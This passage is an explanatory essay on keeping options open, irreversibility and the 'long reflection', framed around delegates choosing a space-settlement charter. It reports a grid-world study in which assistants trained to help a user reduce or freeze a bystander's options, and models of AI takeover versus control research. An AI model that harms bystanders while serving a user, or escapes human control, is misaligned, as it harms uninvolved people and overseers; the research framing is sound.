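Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested whether resisting temptation makes people worse off. Before doing a tedious task, participants ranked menus that did or did not let them read a story during it. A random procedure then determined which menu each person received, so Toussaert could observe some people who had preferred not to have the option but got it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts for people who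 expect to resist temptation but to be worse off for having to. Nearly all of those who faced the temptation resisted.

A tempting option can burden a society that refuses it, much as a craving burdens a person who resists it. The delegates' successors might refuse every year to license asteroid mining and still spend much of each session dealing with companies that want the licences. A permanent ban could spare them this work. This is only an analogy, since the theory and the experiment concern a single person's choices.

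### Having to justify a choice

An extra option can harm people who never use it, because others get the option too. Gerald Dworkin's 1982 article *Is More Choice Better than Less?* rejects a common argument for adding options, that people who don't want them can decline. One of its targets is John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives each person the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. *Dworkin on choice*, notes for a course at Pomona College, gives pollution as an example: most of us want less liberty to pollute than Rawls's principle would seem to allow. Someone who would never pollute a river can still be worse off if everybody may do so.

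Dworkin also argued that having a choice can be a burden in itself. Another set of notes from the course, *Dworkin on Choice*, discusses tests that can identify conditions such as Down's syndrome before birth. Where abortion is legal, these tests make having a child with the condition more of a choice. Other people may then hold the parents responsible for the decision and feel less obliged to help, even if the parents would have had the child anyway.

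In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman (1992) applies similar reasoning to euthanasia. Someone invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but can no longer stay at home without having refused. Similarly, patients with a legal right to die can no longer stay alive by default, and others who see them as choosing to live may expect reasons. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), a critical assessment in *Bioethics*, describes the alleged harm as the burden of having to justify one's continued existence to others. On this argument, offering the choice can do harm even if no patient chooses wrongly. But the argument doesn't show how large the harm is, and patients in great pain may gain more from the option than others lose.

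Preserving an option can burden the people who must keep deciding whether to use it. A region of space stays wild by default if nobody has the power to open it to settlement, but once an assembly has that power, it must explain each refusal to people who want the land.

### One person's options at another's expense

An option may benefit the person who has it and leave someone else with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a simulation. An artificial assistant helped one person, the user, while another, the bystander, pursued goals on the same five-by-five grid, which had walls and movable boxes. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four types of assistant. They trained each type in two ways, either to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much a person's actions influence what happens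 later, or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
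| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The power to freeze the bystander made assistants trained to infer goals far more harmful, but made little difference to those trained to empower the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowering assistants calculated the user's influence as if the bystander moved at random, so they had less reason to freeze the bystander.

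The assistant could also do harm by leaving things as they were. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner at the start, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no goals there. The worlds are tiny and the bystanders never learn to respond, so we can't infer from the percentages how often real assistants would do this. But the assistants did harm without being programmed to, because their training counted only the user's options.

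### What experiments on individuals show

Several experiments suggest that people overvalue having options. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) used a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click earned a small sum. Players had 100 clicks and spent one each time they changed rooms. All the rooms paid the same on average, so players had little to gain by changing rooms. For some players, a door shrank while they were elsewhere and vanished if they ignored it for fifteen clicks. These players changed rooms much more often to stop doors from vanishing, and Ariely later reported that they earned about 15 per cent less. Players still did this when they had more information about the payoffs and more practice. They also kept doors open when they could easily bring back a vanished one, which suggests that they disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility.

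Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, asked students on a photography course to print two of their photographs and keep only one. Some could exchange it over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Those who made a final choice ended up liking their photograph more, although people asked to predict the results expected no difference. When students could choose between the two arrangements, about two-thirds preferred the one that allowed an exchange.

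Researchers have also studied whether having too many options makes people choose badly or not at all. In a study by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers passed a display of either 6 or 24 jams. Of those who stopped, 30 per cent bought jam after seeing the small display and 3 per cent after the large one. But *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Extra options helped in some experiments and did harm in others. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results and found that extra options are more likely to do harm when they are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, when people are unsure what they want, and when they have to choose rather than just browse.

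The delegates are partly in this situation, since the charters are complicated and they disagree about what to aim for. But they have ten years and can pay experts to compare the drafts, while the participants in the experiments chose alone, usually within minutes, and none of them was deciding for later generations.

Shin and Ariely also made the options nearly worthless by design, whereas the delegates expect to lose 80 if they adopt the wrong charter. Their experiment shows that people may give up too much to keep options open, but it does not measure how much a civilisation's options are worth. Gilbert and Ebert's experiment does not show that final choices are better, since the students who grew fonder of their photographs had not picked better ones. If the finding applies to societies at all, people may come to like whichever charter the delegates lock in, so their contentment would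 be poor evidence that the delegates chose well.

### Removing options that reduce other options

People who want to maximise options usually respond to cases like easy nuclear weapons by proposing to remove any option that reduces the options of others. If this rule worked, they could exclude harmful options without having to say which options are good.

Taken strictly, the rule forbids far too much. Astronomers would like to build a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon, which is shielded from the Earth's radio noise. Mining machines nearby would drown out the faint signals the telescope is meant to detect. Mining there would therefore take away the option of the telescope, and protecting the telescope would take away the option of mining around it, so the rule forbids both. It also forbids charter A and charter B, because each excludes the other.

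A looser version removes an option only if it destroys more options than it creates. Applying this version requires a way to compare options. If the telescope rules out forty mining sites, counting favours the mines. An astronomer will reply that the telescope is worth more than all forty, because miners can dig elsewhere but no other site is as quiet. To settle the dispute, we have to judge how much the options are worth.

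Even if people agree on a measure, they still have to decide how much weight to give each person's options. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant that empowered only the user had left the bystander worse off. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and acknowledged that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". Heitzig and Potham's measures of human power weight people differently, but those weights also come from a judgement about fairness.

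The repair also misses harms that leave every person's options intact. Suppose a charter lets settlers run cruel livestock farms. If we count only human options, the farms add some and may remove none. We could count the animals' options too, but we would then have to decide how much a hen's freedom to move matters compared with a farmer's freedom to keep her in a cage.

The repair gives a usable rule in extreme cases. If an option would destroy nearly all the others for nearly everyone, people with very different values can agree to remove it, as long as they think those other options are worth having on the whole. The delegates don't need to settle the dispute between private and common ownership to agree that nobody should steer asteroids towards the Earth.

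The delegates still have to decide how much they would give up to remove the option. A ban on steering asteroids that left both charters open would keep the value of waiting at 84. If the chance of ruin without a ban is 1 per cent, the ban is worth 584 × 0.01, or about 5.8. Its value rises with the danger but never exceeds 24, because beyond that point the delegates would do better to adopt charter A. If they could enforce the ban only by monitoring every spacecraft and everyone aboard, they would have to judge whether the loss of privacy was worth less than 5.8, which they could not do by counting options.

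## Deciding when to stop waiting

A ban on dangerous options may make it safer for the delegates to wait, but the options they keep do no good until somebody uses one. While the provisional rule lasts, nobody lives under either charter. Options can also expire, for instance if a rival country seizes the territory or the countries that now cooperate fall out. Waiting itself closes some options, since many people who would like to settle space this decade will be too old to go in thirty years.

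### What a delay costs

The loss from delay depends partly on how many people would otherwise have lived. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) roughly estimated this for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every century of delay would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

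Bostrom nonetheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically bring settlement forward by only years or decades. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or 10 million years of settlement. So anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of that length to make existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely. On this reasoning, waiting is better only if it makes us safer, and we should stop waiting if each year of delay adds to the danger.

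People who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry, because existing people will die of old age during a long delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers AI that is far more capable than people and might cure ageing. Suppose people alive today can expect another 40 years without it, and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch. Launching it at once would increase their life expectancy even if it had a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone, since 4 per cent of 1,400 is 56 years, which is more than 40. When Bostrom assumes that safety research gradually reduces the danger, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

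Waiting millions of years for a small gain in safety can be right under one moral view, while under another it is right to wait only a few years for a large gain. People who keep options open because they are unsure which moral view is right will therefore still disagree about how long to wait.

### When neither choice can be undone

In climate policy, as the OECD's example showed, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. How long a government should wait depends on which would be harder to undo.

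Suppose severe and mild warming are equally likely, and the government will learn which to expect in ten years. It can spend 40 now on equipment that captures carbon dioxide from chimneys, or wait and spend 40 only if warming will be severe. In that case, the extra ten years of emissions will do permanent damage worth D. Acting now costs 40, and waiting costs, on average,

½ × (40 + D) = 20 + D/2.

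The government should therefore wait only if D is less than 40. Being able to undo a choice is a reason to try that choice first. If the government could sell unneeded equipment for 20, acting now would cost 30 on average, so it should wait only if D is less than 20. If it could later remove the extra carbon dioxide for 10, the delay would never cost it more than that, so it should wait whether or not it could sell the equipment.

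The delegates face a similar problem. They can't call settlers back, but if they wait through a decade in which rival countries are willing to negotiate, they may not get that chance again.

### How many decades the delegates can wait

Suppose each decade of waiting carries a 3 per cent chance that the delegates' successors lose the choice altogether, leaving a future worth 0. If the successors are 90 per cent likely to adopt the better charter, having the choice is worth 84. Leaving it to them for n decades is then worth

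84 × 0.97ⁿ.

Waiting 11 decades is worth 60.1, and waiting 12 is worth 58.3. Adopting charter A today is worth 60, so waiting beats committing to A for at most 11 decades. That limit would be 33 decades if the risk were 1 per cent a decade, but only 3 if it were 10 per cent.

The best time to choose can come before this limit. If the delegates' successors will be 90 per cent reliable after one decade, choosing then is worth 81.5, and each further decade only adds risk. An assembly that kept comparing its position with adopting A at the start could wait for a century while the value of its choice fell from 81.5 to 60.1. At each renewal, it should instead compare choosing now with choosing ten years later.

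Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, derives a rule for when to stop. The model concerns the launch of a very powerful AI system, but it applies whenever people can leave a dangerous situation only by taking a dangerous step. Let S be the probability that humanity survives until a given time, h the rate at which the background danger would destroy it, and p the chance that the step succeeds if people take it then. Their overall chance of success is S × p. Waiting reduces S at the rate h but may increase p, so it is worth waiting as long as

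p′/p > h,

where p′ is the rate at which p is rising. The best time to act is when the two sides are equal. For example, if the chance that the step fails shrinks by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people should act once the chance of failure is down to about 1 per cent. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, they should always act eventually, because waiting forever would make extinction certain.

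Binder also warns that a country may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it faces a 1 per cent annual risk of destruction, it will want to act while the chance of failure is still about 9 per cent. The most threatened countries may therefore want to stop waiting first, even if everyone agrees about the facts.

Now suppose the delegates get better at choosing. Today they have a 40 per cent chance of picking the worse charter. The table shows how long they should wait if this chance halves at regular intervals, the risk of losing the choice stays at 3 per cent a decade, and they can choose only at the end of a decade.

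| Time for the chance of error to halve | Best time to choose | Chance of choosing correctly then | Value of waiting until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | After 30 years | 95% | 80.3 |
| 50 years | After 50 years | 80% | 65.3 |
| 100 years | After 20 years | 65% | 60.4 |
| 200 years | Now | 60% | 60 |

The best wait is longest when wisdom grows at a moderate rate, because fast learners soon have little left to learn and slow learners don't improve enough to make up for the risk. Bostrom's 2026 models of AI safety show the same pattern. Growing wisdom does little to extend the 11-decade limit. Even if successors never made a mistake, the choice would be worth only 92, so waiting for them would beat adopting A today for at most 14 decades.

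### The long reflection and its critics

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a much longer wait, called the "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce existential risk to almost nothing, then work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices such as settling other galaxies. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several descriptions of the idea. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. They would lock in as little as possible and commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more empathy and a better understanding of the world. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

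Ord suggests a period of centuries or more, and expects life and progress in most areas to continue during it, as they did during the Renaissance. Before each step that might lock in much of the future, people would need only enough confidence in their broad aims. They would not have to finish moral philosophy before doing anything bold.

The proposal depends on achieving safety first. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 3 per cent a decade, the chance of still having a choice after 10,000 years is less than one in ten trillion. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. Spread evenly over the century, that is an annual risk more than 150 times as high as the target.

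Robin Hanson argued against the idea in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). His first objection is that irreversible change is common. Many small choices in different places tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Stopping all such change for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing a few disasters, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks only a world government could exert that control.

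His second objection is that the pause might never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* adds that humanity might have to make irreversible choices before the long reflection could begin. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, it might need a world government or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which are the kinds of arrangements people were supposed to reflect on first. The pause would also be unstable. Whoever broke it might be the first to reach the rest of the galaxy, and the more people expected someone to break it, the more reason each would have to go first. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up their own interests for people so far in the future.

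Supporters reply that the long reflection need not stop most change. MichaelA argues that it would rule out only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. A civilisation safe enough to begin the long reflection would probably also have found ways to restrain reckless groups. Ord worries that a world government with a single point of control could itself cause an existential catastrophe. He would prefer the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

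These replies work for rare, visible acts, such as launching a ship to another star, but less well for gradual change. A society can lose a language or come to depend on a technology without anyone deciding that it should, so a ban on momentous decisions would do little to prevent such changes. People could probably carry out a narrow version of the long reflection, but their values and institutions would keep changing during it, and they might lose options that nobody had chosen to close. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so he and Ord disagree mainly about how much change people would have to stop, and for how long.

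Hanson's fear that the pause would never end is harder to answer. People lived with slow technological change for most of history, which suggests they could again. But if they found such a life tolerable, they would have less reason to end the pause.

### Locking in the protection of options

A ban on irreversible acts will last only if someone enforces it and later people find it hard to abolish. In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, a draft circulated for comment, Arel (2025) argues that we would have to lock in both humanity's safety and the process of reflection, because otherwise someone would probably reverse any success eventually. Arel suggests forbidding anyone to leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until the reflection is complete. MacAskill's description of viatopia for Forethought, which counts the long reflection as one possible version,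 has a similar tension. MacAskill recommends keeping a wide variety of futures possible, but also making viatopia's institutions hard to overturn.

In endnotes to *The Precipice*, Ord notes that some options would destroy many others, so we might decide to lock in nothing except a commitment to minimize lock-in. He thinks we could do better by making the options that destroy others slow or difficult to take, as constitutions do when they require a large supermajority for an amendment. He would apply this even to deliberately causing our own extinction, in case later people had good reason to think it best.

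Closing one option to protect many others is not contradictory, but a supermajority requirement makes good changes harder as well as bad ones. Suppose the delegates' successors would have a 5 per cent chance each decade of abolishing the provisional rule by mistake if a simple majority were enough, and a 1 per cent chance if a supermajority were required. Over twenty decades, the requirement would cut the chance of a mistake from 64 to 18 per cent. Suppose also that once there was good reason to end the rule, a simple majority would have a 50 per cent chance each decade of agreeing to do so, and a supermajority only 10 per cent. The requirement would then increase the average wait for a justified change from two decades to ten.

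The voting rule also determines who benefits from a deadlock. If the delegates need two-thirds of the votes to renew the provisional rule, a little over a third of them can end it by voting against renewal. If they need two-thirds to end it, a little over a third can keep it in force indefinitely, as Hanson fears.

Whoever enforces the ban also gains power over everyone else. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that he has long worried that a world government might decay or forbid settling space, but that he now worries more about a competent one that aims to preserve itself and keep its residents content. Such a government might prevent any rival from arising while its population comfortably dwindled to extinction. Residents could have a legal right to leave for other worlds until the end without anyone ever using it.

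### Which options recent proposals keep and close

In 2025 and 2026, MacAskill and others at Forethought proposed several more modest ways of keeping options open. Each of them also closes something.

One approach is to make commitments explicitly temporary, as governments did with the interim agreements for Intelsat. MacAskill recommends this where we don't yet know what a good decision would be, such as how to use resources in space and what rights to give AI systems. A temporary agreement preserves the option of choosing different permanent terms, but it gives up the option of making promises that people can rely on for longer. A company that needed forty years to recover the cost of a Moon base might never build one under a ten-year agreement.

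A reauthorisation clause ends a law unless legislators vote to renew it. Such clauses preserve the option of dropping a bad law that would otherwise survive through inertia, but give up the option of a lasting guarantee. If AI systems turned out to deserve rights, a law that granted those rights for twenty years would let them lapse unless legislators renewed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that such a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of computation. If AI systems came to do most of the world's thinking, far more might change in twenty years than legislators had expected.

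*Beyond Existential Risk*, also from Forethought, proposes an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. The ban would preserve the option of dividing those resources under rules that many countries have agreed on. But while it lasted, nobody could use those resources, including the Sun's energy output, which is about a billion times what reaches the Earth. The ban would also prevent settlements that might survive a disaster on Earth.

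A narrower ban would close off fewer options. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill suggests one that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Another possibility is a clause in new space laws that forbids travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, perhaps with an exception for science. Either would allow the small trial settlements that the delegates could learn from. MacAskill thinks such a clause would meet little resistance. Governments don't seriously discuss rapid expansion into space, presumably because they think it very unlikely within the next few decades.

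The last group of proposals is meant to stop anyone from gaining too much power. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and several branches of government could oversee its use. These measures preserve people's ability to overrule their leaders later, but they also make it harder for good leaders to act quickly. MacAskill notes that a country far ahead in AI could slow down at a crucial moment without fear of being overtaken, but that such a lead would increase the risk of autocracy. Spreading power among many countries reduces that risk, but it removes the lead that would let one country slow down and leaves more countries able to act alone.

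The delegates can judge a temporary ban on claims partly by how it changes the 3 per cent risk. Suppose their chance of error halves every ten years. Without the ban, they should then choose after 30 years. If the ban lowered the risk of losing the choice to 1 per cent a decade, they should wait 50 years. If it led rivals to launch settlers before anyone could enforce it, raising the risk to 10 per cent a decade, the delegates should choose after ten years.

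## Allowing for effects nobody can foresee

So far the delegates have counted only effects that somebody thought to list, such as tyranny under private owners or a rival seizing the territory. Nobody can list everything a vote on space settlement might lead to over the next million years. Supporters of preserving options often think this strengthens their case, since the less we know, the more we seem to gain by leaving decisions to people who know more.

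Greaves and MacAskill give two reasons to expect such strategies to remain worthwhile despite our uncertainty. First, people disagree about how bad extinction would be, but if a large population will exist either way, then on most moral views it is good to keep it out of a permanently bad state. This holds even for someone who expects the future to be bad on balance. Second, society can still fund research or save when it knows too little to act directly. A critic who thinks we can't influence the far future would have to show that no act available today makes a real difference to it, and that research will almost certainly never find one that does.

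Jim Buhler takes their position to be that maximising option value, by avoiding lock-ins and equipping our descendants, is the kind of long-term strategy most robust to uncertainty. He challenges this in *Discussions of Longtermism should focus on the problem of Unawareness*, his 20 October 2025 entry in the EA Forum's *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition*.

### Being unsure and being unaware

Unawareness is failing to conceive of some possible consequences, as opposed to being unsure how likely they are. The delegates are unsure whether private owners would become tyrants, but they have thought of the possibility and can give it a probability. They cannot do this for an effect nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025) adds in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we may have thought of a possibility, but too vaguely to say how good or bad it would be. For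 example, "private owners govern distant settlements" covers a vast number of different histories, some far worse than others.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the benefits of science would not have occurred to them. But Greaves and MacAskill don't think our own unawareness calls for a new way of making decisions. We can add a "catchall" for every possibility we haven't thought of and still calculate expected value. New ideas may later change the figures, but so may any new information, and a decision can still be reasonable given what we knew when we made it.

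Buhler objects that they don't explain how to value the catchall. Greaves and MacAskill accept that unknown good and bad effects cancel out for trivial choices. Where someone goes shopping today may change who is born centuries from now, but we have no reason to expect the change to be for the better or worse. In larger decisions, Buhler argues, we have reasons on both sides. New technologies have often done unforeseen harm, which suggests that the unknown effects of intervening are bad. But people may think of reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, in which case the reasons they have missed would tend to favour acting. Nobody can show that these considerations balance exactly.

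DiGiovanni therefore represents the expected value of an act as a range, with one value for each reasonable way of filling in what we don't know. One act is better than another only if its value is higher under every one of these ways. If each act has the higher value under some of them, we cannot compare the two.

Suppose the delegates' successors are 90 per cent reliable, so waiting is worth 84, which is 24 more than charter A. Suppose also that unforeseen side effects could make waiting anywhere from 40 worse to 40 better, compared with adopting A. The table shows how these effects change the difference between the two options.

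| Case | Lead before side effects | Lead with side effects |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 24 | −16 to +64 |
| Waiting brings a further gain of 5 | 29 | −11 to +69 |
| Successors never make a mistake | 32 | −8 to +72 |
| Side effects are at most 20 either way | 24 | +4 to +44 |

If waiting and adopting A were equally good, a further gain of 5 would make waiting better. Here, that gain doesn't settle which is better, and neither would perfect successors. To settle it, the delegates would need a further gain of more than 16, or a reason to believe in a narrower range.

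*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) limits the conclusion to reasons based on the total good of everyone affected. The delegates may still have other reasons, such as honesty towards the countries they represent, so the conclusion doesn't mean that they may as well choose at random.

### Whether more options would go with better futures

DiGiovanni sets two tests for a long-term strategy and credits the idea to Anni Leskelä. A strategy has outcome robustness if achieving its immediate aim would make the future better, counting all the effects. It has implementation robustness if acting on it would achieve that aim without side effects that outweigh the benefit. For the advice to preserve options, the first test is whether having more options would correlate with better futures, and the second is whether a given act would actually preserve or add options.

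Buhler argues that option value passes the first test only if later people improve the future enough to outweigh any harm we do in preserving their options. We can foresee ways this condition could fail, such as our successors being careless or selfish. Buhler adds that whether option value passes also depends on matters we barely understand, such as whether digital minds could be conscious and how their development would go.

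DiGiovanni tests the case for focusing on lock-in with a model of research into keeping AI systems under human control. Before civilisation spreads into space, it might lock in the values of AI systems that have taken over, of benevolent humans, or of malevolent humans. A fourth category covers everything else. In one version, the research lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chances of the other three by 1, 0.1 and 0.9 points. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research changes expected value by

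−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni invented these figures and thinks we have no good reason to prefer one set to the other. The labels "benevolent humans" and "AI takeover" are both vague, so the first is not obviously better than the second. Humans might, for example, reflect less than the AI systems would before making their values permanent.

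The delegates need to know how far apart the end states are in value, as well as how they rank. Suppose they all rank well-run settlements above poor ones, and poor ones above tyranny. A measure moves 10 percentage points of probability from poor settlements to well-run ones, and 1 point from poor settlements to tyranny. It does harm overall if the gap in value between poor settlements and tyranny is more than ten times the gap between well-run settlements and poor ones.

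Longtermists who doubt that humanity's survival is good sometimes turn to preventing lock-ins other than extinction. Buhler replies that almost any such measure also affects the risk of extinction, so doubts about survival apply to it too. Buhler extends this objection to equipping our descendants, asking why we should think it good to make them more capable if we can't tell whether it is good for them to exist.

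The answer depends on why we doubt that their existence is good. If we expect them to do more harm than good, we have reason to fear giving them more power. But if we only doubt that creating happy people makes the world better, we can still want those who will exist anyway to choose well, so that doubt gives the delegates little reason to stop preparing their successors.

### Whether an act really adds options

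An act meant to keep options open may close them. In DiGiovanni's example, research on controlling AI might make companies complacent and so increase the risk of a takeover. It might also intensify a race that ends in a war with new weapons, and humanity could lose its options that way instead.

Building up later people's capacity seems safer, because it doesn't require us to know what they should do. In a series on unawareness, DiGiovanni considers two ways of doing this. The more visible way is to build a movement, promote certain values or gain influence over governments, so that people who share our values will have more power later. But such power has many components, including bargaining strength and protection from catastrophe, and increasing one may reduce another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make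 people more likely to lose control of the AI.

Quieter ways to preserve options, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively, could also backfire. If one donor saves, others may do the same and fail to fund an urgent project that would have done great good. Even thinking about which projects are robust may leave someone with a worse plan than before.

DiGiovanni expects some readers to see these worries as nitpicking, and they do look small next to the benefits of having more money and knowledge. The reply is that we notice those benefits because we intend them, and unintended effects on the far future could be larger. But this shows only that savings and research might backfire. The benefits are in doubt only if the way we weigh them against the possible harms is also arbitrary, which is harder to believe about an evening spent thinking than about a large political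 movement.

*One counterexample is enough* (2026), a forum post by AJ van Hoek, draws the more constructive lesson from unawareness that we should put less effort into predicting the future and more into preserving our ability to correct our predictions. This gives people a reason to value options even when they can't say what the options are for. But any measure to preserve that ability will also have unforeseen effects. The provisional rule would let the delegates correct a mistake about charter A, but they would still have to ask what else ten years of the rule might do.

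### What better-informed successors would agree on

The reply that bears most directly on keeping options open is *Two kinds of deference and the normative premise*. A contributor called jc posted it on 17 August 2026, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). It compares adopting charter A now with learning first and then choosing from a set that includes A and B:

1. The successors might learn many different things, including things that nobody today can imagine.
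2. Whatever they learn, they will choose the option that they then rank highest.
3. Charter A will still be available, so they will never choose anything they rank below it.
4. Therefore all the possible successors, whatever they have learned, will rank their own choice at least as high as A, and some may rank it higher.

The conclusion resembles Good's theorem about free evidence, but it requires neither exact probabilities nor a list of possible discoveries. The delegates need only good reason to trust that their successors are better informed and judge by the same standard. The post compares them to a patient who hasn't read the research but still learns something about two treatments when a trusted doctor recommends one. DiGiovanni concludes that we are never justified in preferring one act to another on the basis of its total consequences, so a single exception would refute his conclusion.

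The argument applies only if learning removes no options and has no consequences of its own large enough to dominate the comparison. The provisional rule fails the first condition if a rival seizes the territory. Strictly speaking, it fails even if the territory stays safe, because any delay rules out settling now. The delegates might accept that loss as small and known.

The second restriction is harder to meet. The side effects of between −40 and +40 come from the ten-year wait, but the successors' agreement concerns only the choice they make at the end of it. By then they may all rank charter B above A, yet the wait may have done more harm than the better choice can repair. Unawareness raises the question of whether the side effects are too small to matter, so we can't simply assume that they are.

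Some real policies come close to meeting both restrictions. Suppose a commission has finished its report, and the delegates take an afternoon to read it before they vote. They lose no options, and there is no reason to expect the unforeseen effects of an afternoon's delay to be either good or bad. The argument therefore supports checking a calculation or asking an expert before an irreversible vote, but it weakens as the wait grows longer and begins to change what governments and companies do.

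The second step also assumes that the successors can rank the options. DiGiovanni describes people who think longer and find an act clearly better than doing nothing, but can't compare it with what they would have done anyway. In DiGiovanni's view, they had no reason to think longer. Similarly, successors who can't compare B with A might still pick B, even though they don't rank it at least as high as A.

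The delegates could close this gap by instructing their successors to adopt A unless they find B clearly better. All the successors would then end up with A or something they rank higher. But the instruction improves the outcome only if some of them can make the comparison. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in July 2026, DiGiovanni accepted that people could in principle learn enough to compare acts by their total consequences, but said the bar "seems very high" because they would have to understand an enormously complex web of causes. If he is right, the successors would probably be no better able than the delegates to compare the charters, even after ten years of study.

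### Leaving out what nobody can assess

Another response is "bracketing", which means basing a decision only on the consequences we can assess. It treats the rest as giving no reason either way, without assuming they cancel out. Using it, the delegates would set aside the range from −40 to +40 and wait, because waiting leads by 24 on the effects they can estimate.

The result depends on how we divide up the consequences. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) describe two versions of bracketing in *Results*, their report on a competition that drew 76 essays on DiGiovanni's argument. In the bottom-up version, we judge which act is better for each individual, then combine the clear answers. In the top-down version, we make the same comparison for every possible group, then follow the clear answer from the largest group that has one.

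These versions can lead to different choices about the charters. Suppose waiting is clearly worse for a few people who will soon be too old to settle, and whether it is better or worse for each of the others is unclear. The bottom-up version then favours adopting A. But waiting might be clearly better for everyone alive over the next fifty years as a group, even if nobody can say which of them will benefit. If so, and if the answer is unclear for every larger group, the top-down version favours waiting.

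Bracketing also tends to leave out the effects that longtermists most want to secure. The main reason for preserving options is to improve the far future, and effects on the far future are the hardest to assess. DiGiovanni suggests that people who accept bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term causes. They could still support the provisional rule, but for its effects over the next few decades.

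Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours one act instead of requiring it to win on every estimate. One of the proposed formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If waiting is worth between 44 and 124 and adopting A is worth exactly 60, the score for waiting is

(84 − 60) / (40 + 0) = 0.6.

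A further gain of 5 raises the score to 0.725, so small improvements count again. Vinding thinks this kind of rule favours research and flexible resources, which would support much of the usual advice about options. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that we can say where the ranges begin and end. Those limits can change the decision. If the worst possible side effect were −100 instead of −40, the midpoint for waiting would fall to 54 and the score to about −0.09. The delegates would then have to prefer A because of a worst case they cannot estimate precisely.

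In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley argued that people who use ranges can still reject some acts. Suppose there are no side effects, and the delegates can say only that state 1, in which private owners govern well, has a probability between 30 and 80 per cent. Someone offers them a compromise charter worth 45 in either state. Neither A nor B beats it throughout the range, since A is worth only 30 at one end and B only 32 at the other. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth between 46 and 56 throughout the range, so the delegates can reject the compromise without settling on a probability. This is an exception to DiGiovanni's conclusion, though it doesn't tell them whether to wait.

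### How wide the ranges should be

If side effects could change the lead by at most 20 in either direction, waiting would be better on every estimate. Many of DiGiovanni's critics think reasonable ranges are much narrower than DiGiovanni supposes.

Greaves and MacAskill consider what it would take for spending on AI safety to do less good than buying bed nets against malaria, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. This would happen if the expected number of future people were only 100 trillion, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed 0.001 per cent of that risk. The spending would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think these assumptions are unreasonable and, with less confidence, that no reasonable range would include such a low figure.

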